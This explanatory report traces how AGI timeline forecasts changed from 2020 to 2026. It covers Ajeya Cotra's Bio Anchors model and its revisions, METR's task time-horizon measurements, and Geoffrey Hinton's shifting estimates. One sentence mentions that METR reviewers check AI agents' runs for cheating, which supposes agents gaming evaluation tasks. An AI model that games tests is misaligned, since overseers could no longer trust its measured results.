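# How Individual Researchers Revised Their AGI Timeline Estimates, 2020–2026

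## What an AGI timeline estimate says and why it changes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, and an AGI timeline estimate is a forecast of when such a system will first exist. Researchers were making and revising these forecasts long before chatbots. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project. This forecasting group also published AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI comes to automate its own development.

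The record of AGI timeline estimates has become much fuller since 2020, and many researchers now publish probabilities along with their reasons. Some have moved their dates by decades, some have moved them earlier and then later, and others have kept the same date throughout. Comparing these dates takes some care, because two people who both name 2032 may be making quite different claims.

### One forecast, several dates

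A complete estimate consists of a milestone and a probability distribution over the dates when it might be reached. The single year in a headline summarizes that distribution. For example, an invented forecaster, Ana, allows only six possible years, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Year | Chance that AGI first arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% |
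| 2030 | 15% | 40% |
| 2032 | 15% | 55% |
| 2040 | 20% | 75% |
| 2060 | 15% | 90% |
| 2100 | 10% | 100% |

Ana's mode, the most likely year, is 2028. Her median, the first year by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is 2032. Her mean, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is about 2043. She could honestly give any of the three as "her date". The mean depends heavily on the far end of the table, which is a good reason to report medians. If Ana moves the last 10% from 2100 to 2200, her mean rises to about 2053, but her mode and median don't change. If she gives that 10% to "never", she has no mean, but her median is still 2032.

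Real forecasts also have a longer tail on the late side. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years before the median, and his 90th was 2085, more than fifty years after it.

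Early in 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 group had pushed back its forecast. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles had compared the mode (the most likely date) of its old forecast with a different statistic from its new model, so some of the reported delay came from the change of statistic. The new figure was the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ from the median of many simulated runs because the inputs interact.

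### Four things that move a published date

Most readers assume that a timeline estimate changes because of new evidence. Each of the following invented examples starts again from Ana's median of 2032. In the first, she sees an AI finish a kind of project that she had not expected for two more years, and she moves her median to 2030.

A forecaster can also change the date by correcting or replacing the model behind it. Ana finds that her spreadsheet counted the growth in chip supply twice, and she moves her estimate to 2036 in a week without any AI news. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because the new model treated AI's effect on the speed of AI research differently. The group wrote that rebuilding the model had changed its views more than the new empirical evidence had. Such a revision can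 be sound, but the later date does not mean that AI progress has slowed.

An estimate can also change because the forecaster changes the definition of AGI. Ana used to forecast an AI that can do every office job. She now forecasts one that can do most of them, so her estimate moves to 2029 even though she expects the same events. Question wording can also change a whole group's estimate. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate among AI academics was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

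Finally, an estimate can change because time passes without AGI arriving. If AGI has not arrived by 1 January 2029, Ana has to spread the 25% probability she had given to 2028 over later years, and her median moves from 2032 to 2040. An exact formula gives the size of this shift, and it matters most for people who have held one date for decades.

### Why revisions should not be predictable

Suppose another forecaster, Ben, has a median of 2035 and is waiting for a test next year of whether an AI can complete a month-long research project unaided. If the AI succeeds, Ben will raise his probability of AGI by 2035 to 80%. If it fails, he will lower it to 30%. He gives success a 40% chance. His probability today must then be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, which is what a median of 2035 means. Ben knows he will revise his estimate, but the expected revision is zero because a 40% chance of going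 up 30 points balances a 60% chance of going down 20.

If Ben becomes more hopeful and gives success a 70% chance, the sum becomes 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. He now thinks AGI by 2035 is more likely than not, so he contradicts himself if he keeps publishing 2035 as his median while expecting the test to bring it forward. He should shorten his median now instead of waiting for the result.

The argument holds exactly for the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2035, and for the mean date where there is one. It holds only loosely for medians. If success would give Ben a median of 2031 and failure one of 2045, the average weighted by his original 40% chance of success is about 2039. That is four years later than his current median, even though he has made no mistake. The argument also doesn't require moves in both directions to be equally common. Someone who gives AGI a small chance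 of arriving each year will move their estimate slightly later in most years, and the small chance of a large move earlier, if AGI arrives, balances this drift.

Lifland expected that fixing undiscovered errors in his group's 2025 model would push its forecast later, so he put his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, compared with the model's December 2028. He also moved the replacement model's estimate from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for unknown errors and partly because the model left out shortages of training data.

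In November 2026, several forecasters announced shorter timelines. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, said many of these changes "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". He thought the AI companies' own statements had given the forecasters the same information months earlier. One revision isn't enough to settle whether he is right, because an honest forecaster can be surprised in the same direction two or three times. Settling it takes a long series of revisions and a test of how much a person's probabilities have moved in total.

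### METR's time horizon

Much of the evidence behind the revisions of 2025 and 2026 comes from one chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The chart shows METR's estimate of each leading model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure.

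*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, describes the procedure. METR starts with well over a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt them, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI agent attempts every task six times (about eight in the earlier version, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*), and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

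METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h is the 50% horizon, since at t = h the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%. If β were 1 it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β were 0.6, about a tenth. The choice of success rate can therefore change a headline figure by a large factor without any difference in the AI.

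A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR adds that its human times resemble those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

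The first four readings in the published series below date from January 2026, when METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The reading for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is the one Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gives in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
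| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR's reading: May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week, on a new set of tasks |

METR's way of measuring time horizons also changed. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the newer ones. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

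By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. METR has few very long tasks, so its fitted curve is poorly constrained when a model completes most of them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Any forecast from the summer of 2026 that relies on a precise horizon above 16 hours therefore has very little evidence for that figure.

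Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's 20 November update, which adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, reached the press through The Information. The figure is less certain than those of 2025 because most human times for the new tasks are estimates.

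An estimate of when AGI will arrive depends more on how fast the horizon is growing than on any single measurement of it. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt 2025). METR's January 2026 release gave 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, and the November update gives about 3.6 months.

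These differences can shift a forecast by more than a year. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours to a working month of about 167 hours requires five doublings, which take 35 months at the original rate, 18 months at the November rate and under 15 months at 89 days each. The AI Futures Project starts its forecast similarly. It extends METR's line, guesses which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, and then bends the line down if money, chips or energy run short, or up if AI speeds up AI research or doublings become easier at long horizons. The required horizon is a matter of judgment, so two people with the same chart can differ on it by several doublings.

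Outside checks have mostly supported METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow but weakened confidence in the horizons' levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by only a little over four months at the November rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also alter the doubling time.

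Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different weakness using data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. For tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts how hard a task is for an AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This made some of the early growth after GPT-4 easier to achieve, but all of the growth since GPT-5 has been above 30 minutes.

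The chart leaves out work that nobody can score automatically. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents had a 46% success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on those of four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. On that work the 50% horizon is a few hours at most, compared with a work week on METR's tasks.

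In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam drew the harshest conclusion from such figures. He estimates that the time horizon for real work at 80% success is about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening. METR had warned that its tasks are tidier than paid work, so a gap is unsurprising, and the comparison covers only June to October, a short period from which to infer a trend. But anyone who reads an AGI date directly off METR's line is assuming that performance on messy work will catch up.

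## Ajeya Cotra: from 2050 to 2040, and after

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra posted *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was a major funder of AI safety work and had asked her for an estimate. Transformative AI is software with as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined the term measurably, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. An AI could do this without matching people at every task.

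### How the 2020 model works

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then when a developer could afford it. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train.

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked to biology for reference points, the "anchors" of the title. The most important was the human brain, which she estimated runs at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model might need to be about that large. The compute needed to train it then depends on how many examples it learns from and how long each one is. Cotra called that length the effective horizon and measured it in subjective seconds, the time a brain-sized model would need to work through the example. The horizon is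 about one second for a language model guessing the next word, but it might be hours or days for a model that learns from whether whole projects succeed.

The training compute estimate depends heavily on the horizon. With 20 trillion examples, close to the median in Cotra's report, and a horizon of 32 seconds, training takes 10^15 × 32 × (2 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^29 FLOP. With a horizon of three hours, it takes about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, more than 300 times as much. This example uses a single round number for each quantity, while Cotra used a wide range.

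Her other anchors were the computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood, the computation needed to train a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. A billion seconds of life at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to 10^24 FLOP, only a little more than GPT-3's training took, while the evolution anchor is many orders of magnitude higher. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and combined them into one probability distribution over the computation required. She gave about an 80% chance that 2020 methods would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation.

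To estimate when a developer could afford the computation, Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double about every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result at about the same pace, and she forecast growth in what a developer would spend on its largest training run. A billion dollars bought 10^26 FLOP in 2020. By 2030, on her trends, hardware would be 16 times cheaper and algorithms 16 times more efficient, so a billion dollars would buy the equivalent of about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP at 2020 algorithmic efficiency. The 32-second example needs about 25 times as much, so the developer would have to spend $25 billion.

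For each year, Cotra compared the amount of computation a developer could afford with her probability distribution over the amount needed for training. If 30% of the probability lies below the affordable amount in some year, the model gives a 30% chance that someone could pay for the training run by that year. Building the system could take longer.

She estimated about a 15% chance by 2036 and almost 80% by 2100, with a median of about 2050 (2052 in the model itself). She later wrote that these figures were close to her overall view in 2020, but that her personal probabilities varied a good deal with the day and how someone phrased the question.

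### The August 2022 update

Two years later Cotra brought her median forward by about ten years. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the new figures and her reasons.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | 2020 estimate | August 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | not stated | 2036 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
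| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra's odds that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 rose threefold, from 15:85 to 35:65. She noted that this implies her observations and further thinking since 2020 were three times as likely in a world where it arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

The reason she ranked as most important was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities. In her example, human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, but only one if they already had AI developers that sped up the field tenfold.

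This reason is partly a change of definition and partly a change of belief. Cotra still defined transformative AI by the same effect, but she changed her mind about the least capable system that would bring it about. In the illustration, the AI scientist arrives nine years sooner, which is a real change in the forecast. But her probability now applied to the AI developer, which is easier to build, so part of the shift comes from forecasting an earlier event. A commenter objected that researchers also need computing power for experiments, so automating their labor might not speed up the field nearly as much. Cotra returned to this point in 2026.

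The lower bar also changed her view of training. She had thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that teaching it to do so would take very long training examples, with a median horizon of several subjective hours. A model that only has to speed up AI research can learn coding from short examples and the enormous amount of existing code. This changed an assumption in her forecasting model, and she said she had seen little evidence in two years that machines could learn to learn efficiently with little compute.

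For the same reason, she added an anchor based on scaling up a language model like GPT-3 to roughly brain size. Her shortest horizon range had averaged about 32 subjective seconds, compared with about one second for a pure language model. The new anchor therefore needs about 1/32 as much computation, which would be available about 2.7 years sooner if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly the rate in her original model.

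In 2020 Cotra had extended the existing trends in hardware and algorithms. She now expected both to steepen, because profitable AI products would attract more research money and AI systems would do some of the research. She credited the researchers Carl Shulman and Tom Davidson for this change. She also corrected an error in her starting price for computation. Three underestimates, of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 times, meant that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. At 3.6-fold annual growth, this correction brings every date forward by a little under two years.

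Only two of her reasons for earlier dates were new evidence about AI progress. Larger models had kept improving, but she had already expected this, so it changed her estimate only modestly. Some benchmark scores had also risen faster than forecasters predicted. A commenter replied that two tests, MATH and MMLU, accounted for most of the surprise, and that developers had beaten them with simple methods and a great deal of computation. This hardly counts against Cotra's view, since her model assumes that more computation produces the gains.

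She also gave reasons for later dates. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper showed that language models use computation most efficiently when training data grows in proportion to model size. Her report had used an older estimate, in which data grew as the 0.8 power of size. Under the new result, a model ten times larger needs ten times the data, instead of about six times. A commenter asked how finding a more efficient way to train could make AGI later. Cotra answered that it depends on what is held fixed. She had based the model's size on the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. Someone who fixed the level of performance instead would move their date earlier.

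The exchange shows a weakness in the method. Another commenter suggested that brains may be oversized for the data they get, because an animal can't easily double its lifetime of experience, so a much smaller network with more data might perform as well. If so, the method is wrong to hold brain size fixed.

Cotra was also surprised that companies had not found more valuable uses for language models, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding tools that people liked better than Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. She published this observation three months before ChatGPT was released.

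Cotra thought her reasons for earlier dates were much stronger than her reasons for later ones. By her account, the changes came mainly from further thought and conversation, and much less from reacting to events. She also named pressures in both directions. A large change would make her earlier work look worse, which encouraged her to move too little. But most of her friends expected AGI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

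### A sudden drop after 2040

One commenter was surprised by how sharply the yearly increase in Cotra's new figures slows after 2040. Her probability of transformative AI rises from 35% to 50% between 2036 and 2040, or 3.75 points a year, and then to 60% by 2050, or 1 point a year. The commenter thought that if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, the chance of it arriving in the following ten years should be well above the 20% her figures imply.

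Percentage points per year slightly overstate the drop after 2040, because she puts half of the probability by that year. A fairer measure is the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before. On her figures, this is about 4.4% a year from 2030 to 2036, 6.3% from 2036 to 2040, and 2.2% from 2040 to 2050, so it still falls by almost two thirds after 2040.

Cotra defended the shape of her distribution by arguing that spending on the largest training runs was rising fast from a low base, so each year brought a big increase in computation and a good chance of crossing the threshold for transformative AI. If transformative AI had not come by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that spending.

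Her own inputs allow a rough test. If spending stopped growing, and cheaper hardware and better algorithms each doubled effective compute every two and a half years, effective compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The model would then move through the range of possible compute requirements at a little over 40% of its former speed. If the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, the yearly chance falls from 6.3% to about 2.7%, which accounts for most of the drop. The rest could come from a point she made in a footnote, that if she were wrong about most of the models behind her early dates, she would fall back on simple priors and her probability would climb very slowly. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, those models would probably have failed.

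So she can defend a decline, but the commenter seems right to reply that a sharp one in 2040 requires her to know when the spending boom will end. If she were unsure whether growth would slow in 2032 or 2048, the curve would bend gradually. A straight line from her 35% in 2036 to her 60% in 2050 puts the median at about 2044, so the bend makes the median, her most quoted figure, up to four years earlier.

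Her early figures similarly made the late 2020s less likely than the years just before them, because she gave a 10% chance by 2026 and only 5 points more by 2030. When readers pointed this out, she agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and said she was tempted to move the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Alexander's reassessment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who declines to publish dates of his own, attacked the method in a December 2021 essay that called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarized the argument in 2022, in a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Katja Grace*. The summary begins with Moravec, who had forecast human-level AI for 2010 by a method much like Cotra's, estimating the brain's computation and extending the trend in computing power. His estimate of 10^13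 FLOP per second was a hundredth of Cotra's, but that changes the forecast by only a few years. In 2008, two years early, computers reached the power he had forecast, but human-level AI did not follow.

Cotra could reply that Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a brain-sized program and left out the far larger amount needed to train it. Yudkowsky worried that any such estimate depends on the methods current when it is made. He expected a new approach to AI that nobody could express as a steady gain in efficiency, and he thought researchers would find one well before the 2050s if the existing approach was going to take that long.

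Alexander returned to the question in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra had assumed. He found only one break in the trends since her report, a jump in time horizons around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering. He thought it too small to be the new approach Yudkowsky had predicted. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, because he had allowed for two routes to an earlier date, a new approach or faster success with the old one, and AI seems to be on the second. Yudkowsky thinks events have proved his critique correct.

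Alexander traced the error to Cotra's inputs, relying on John Crox's 2025 review of a model that Davidson had published in 2023. Davidson had kept the Bio Anchors framework and added the feedback from AI systems that help with AI research, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains, and his median was 2043. Crox compared the growth rates in both models with those Epoch AI had measured since 2020. Both models forecast that effective compute, which combines computation and algorithmic progress, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Computation alone had grown 3.6-fold a year.

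Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computation had been quite close. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two and a half years because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark more easily than to a transformative task. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. She had warned in the report that algorithmic progress was the input she had spent the least time on.

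Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. The figures below give the time needed to close that gap under each choice, assuming for simplicity that growth is constant.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, not lengthened | 4.7-fold | 18 |
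| Measured algorithmic progress, other inputs as forecast | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All measured values | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's actual median was later than the 2042 in the top row because her growth rates slowed over time. Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model and got 2030. The table supports Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to current estimates. The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, leaving an estimate close to the one based on the brain alone.

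In 2022, a commenter under Cotra's update had questioned the faulty input, asking whether she still assumed a doubling every two and a half years, since Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI thought newer data pointed to about one year. In the table above, a one-year doubling would give about 16 years. None of the reasons she listed was a direct increase in this rate, although she expected research to speed up later.

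Two other critics came close to identifying the problem. A blogger writing as Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses. He mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly and mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that Cotra had entered key rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. That would help explain why it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's common median forecast.

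Some of Alexander's readers disputed whether bad inputs fully explained the error in Cotra's forecast. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. The commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although by her own account it came mostly from thinking, not from events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom in choosing the rate because only one study of the kind existed, and that rounding its figure up instead of down would still have produced a date that was far too late. The commenter answered that her 2022 changes proved she had freedom, since they showed several reasonable versions of the model with earlier dates.

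Alexander and the commenter each have a point. The second row of the table supports Alexander on the algorithm figure. The commenter is right about the rest, since Cotra moved her estimate a decade earlier in 2022 using mostly the same facts. The commenter accepted that the social explanation is very hard to disprove. A revision that comes from rethinking also doesn't need an outside event to justify it if the earlier reasoning contained a mistake. Most of the mistakes Cotra found in 2022 had skewed her estimate in the same direction, as did the one she missed.

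### Shorter dates, and the extrapolation of November 2026

After the 2022 post, Cotra gave a shorter estimate in an online comment. She stated it relative to another forecaster's dates, and a reader worked out that it meant a 25% chance by about 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. The reader also found that the 2020 model had given those dates about a fifth as much probability. But the new estimate was for a considerably weaker milestone than the transformative AI forecast in 2020, so part of the move from 2040 reflects the easier target.

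In October 2025 Cotra told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the world might be approaching an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. She publishes and scores yearly predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. By March 2026 she considered her January forecast for METR's time horizon much too low.

As Cotra's forecast dates got closer, the exact definition of the milestone mattered more. In January 2026 she defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, called the 25% threshold fairly arbitrary and warned that, for anyone expecting powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can double or triple the expected wait.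 She contrasted full automation with "adequacy", the point where AI systems can make some progress without any people, however slowly. An AI company could reach adequacy long before it could fire its researchers with little effect on its progress.

On 6 November 2026, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI research was already speeding up sharply. She drew on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, and she said the opinions were her own.

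She works backward from this doubling to what it implies about the researchers. In her account, capability is training compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. They must improve three times as fast if they normally account for half of progress, and two and a half times as fast if they account for two thirds. She used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

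Cotra then answered the 2022 objection about experiments by assuming that labor and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms. With computing power growing as before, output rises with the square root of labor, so tripling output takes nine times the labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes more labor each month. She estimated that the present boost to labor was about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed. She called this estimate very uncertain but noted that Anthropic's staff reported a boost of about twelvefold.

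The tenfold figure is sensitive to the twofold speedup it starts from. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, applying Cotra's first two steps to that range gives a labor boost of 2.6 to 25 times.

The claim about superintelligence assumes that better models speed up research, which produces still better models, so the pace keeps rising. The post's subtitle reads, "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The conclusion depends almost entirely on that compounding. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, it would make as much progress in the next twelve months as it used to make in two years, which is a lot but well short of an explosion. If the pace instead doubled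 again every six months, a rate invented for illustration, the same twelve months would bring more than four years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the following twelve about 17.

"Within a year" is the result of a calculation with a stated assumption, and Cotra herself calls it "naive". Because it is a conditional result and not a median, it isn't comparable to her overall estimates of 2050 and 2040. It also refers to a different milestone, since superintelligence lies far beyond the AI developer in her 2022 estimate. The argument clearly raised her concern, though. She called the METR assessment the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, and wrote that, taken naively, it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI 2027 group.

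How much weight the condition deserves is still disputed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the continued speedup. OpenAI published richer data the same month and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra said the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

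## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis: shorter ranges from 2023 to 2026

Cotra published a model, so readers can trace each of her revisions to a particular input. Other prominent scientists give only a range, usually in interviews. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early research on the neural networks behind today's AI, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. All three now expect powerful AI sooner than they once did, though some of their revisions are smaller than the headlines suggest.

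Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis usually give their estimates in years from the time they are speaking. Someone who says "five to ten years" in 2025 and repeats it in 2026 has moved the window from 2030–2035 to 2031–2036. Keeping the original dates would mean saying "four to nine years" in 2026. Repeating the phrase isn't always a mistake, since a person who gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year will always expect the same wait.

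### Hinton: the far end moves closer

Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly to speak freely about AI's dangers. The LessWrong post *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* quotes his interviews from that spring. On 25 March he told CBS that until recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. On 1 May the New York Times quoted him as saying he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away "or even longer". Both versions of his old estimate are recollections, and they describe slightly different milestones, so it is unclear exactly how far he moved.

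His new estimate was just as uncertain. On 3 May he tweeted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". In a Guardian interview that Technology Times reprinted, he wouldn't rule out a year or two, or 100 years. Later that month he told NPR, in a broadcast transcribed by KUAC (2023), that he had gone from 30 to 50 years to "maybe only five", which left out the upper end of his new range.

His main reason was a new view of how machines learn. He had assumed that computer models were inferior to the brain and would improve by becoming more like it, but by 2023 he suspected that they already learned better. A large language model had about a trillion connections to the brain's 100 trillion, yet he guessed that GPT-4 held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, which works out to 100,000 times as much per connection. He credited backpropagation, the training method that adjusts every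 connection to reduce the network's errors, which he thinks the brain probably doesn't use. Digital models can also share what they learn, because ten thousand copies can study different data and average the changes to their connections, while people have to teach each other slowly.

Two chatbot responses that surprised Hinton added to this. A Google chatbot seemed to understand a joke he told it. He also gave GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and every room must be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to paint the blue rooms yellow.

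The comparison of connections is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person could read, so some of its extra knowledge must come from the extra data and not from a better learning method. Both arguments are reasons to think that digital systems can overtake people without first imitating the brain, which removes a long delay from the forecast. But neither includes a rate of progress, so they can't show whether this will take five years or 20.

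| Date | What Hinton said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023, as he recalled it that May | 30 to 50 years, or longer | 2053–2073, or later |
| March 2023 | 20 years or less | by 2043 |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 |
| April 2025 | "a good chance" of 10 years or less | by 2035 |
| January 2026 | about 10 years | about 2036 |
| 11 November 2026 | "might happen within 10 years" | by 2036 |
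| Mid-November 2026 | 3 to 10 years | 2029–2036 |

The April 2025 figure comes from a second CBS interview, reported in PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. The January 2026 figure comes from BBC Newsnight, as reported in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). The far end of Hinton's window is now about six and a half years earlier than it was in May 2023. The near end is about 18 months later, because three years from November 2026 is later than five years from May 2023.

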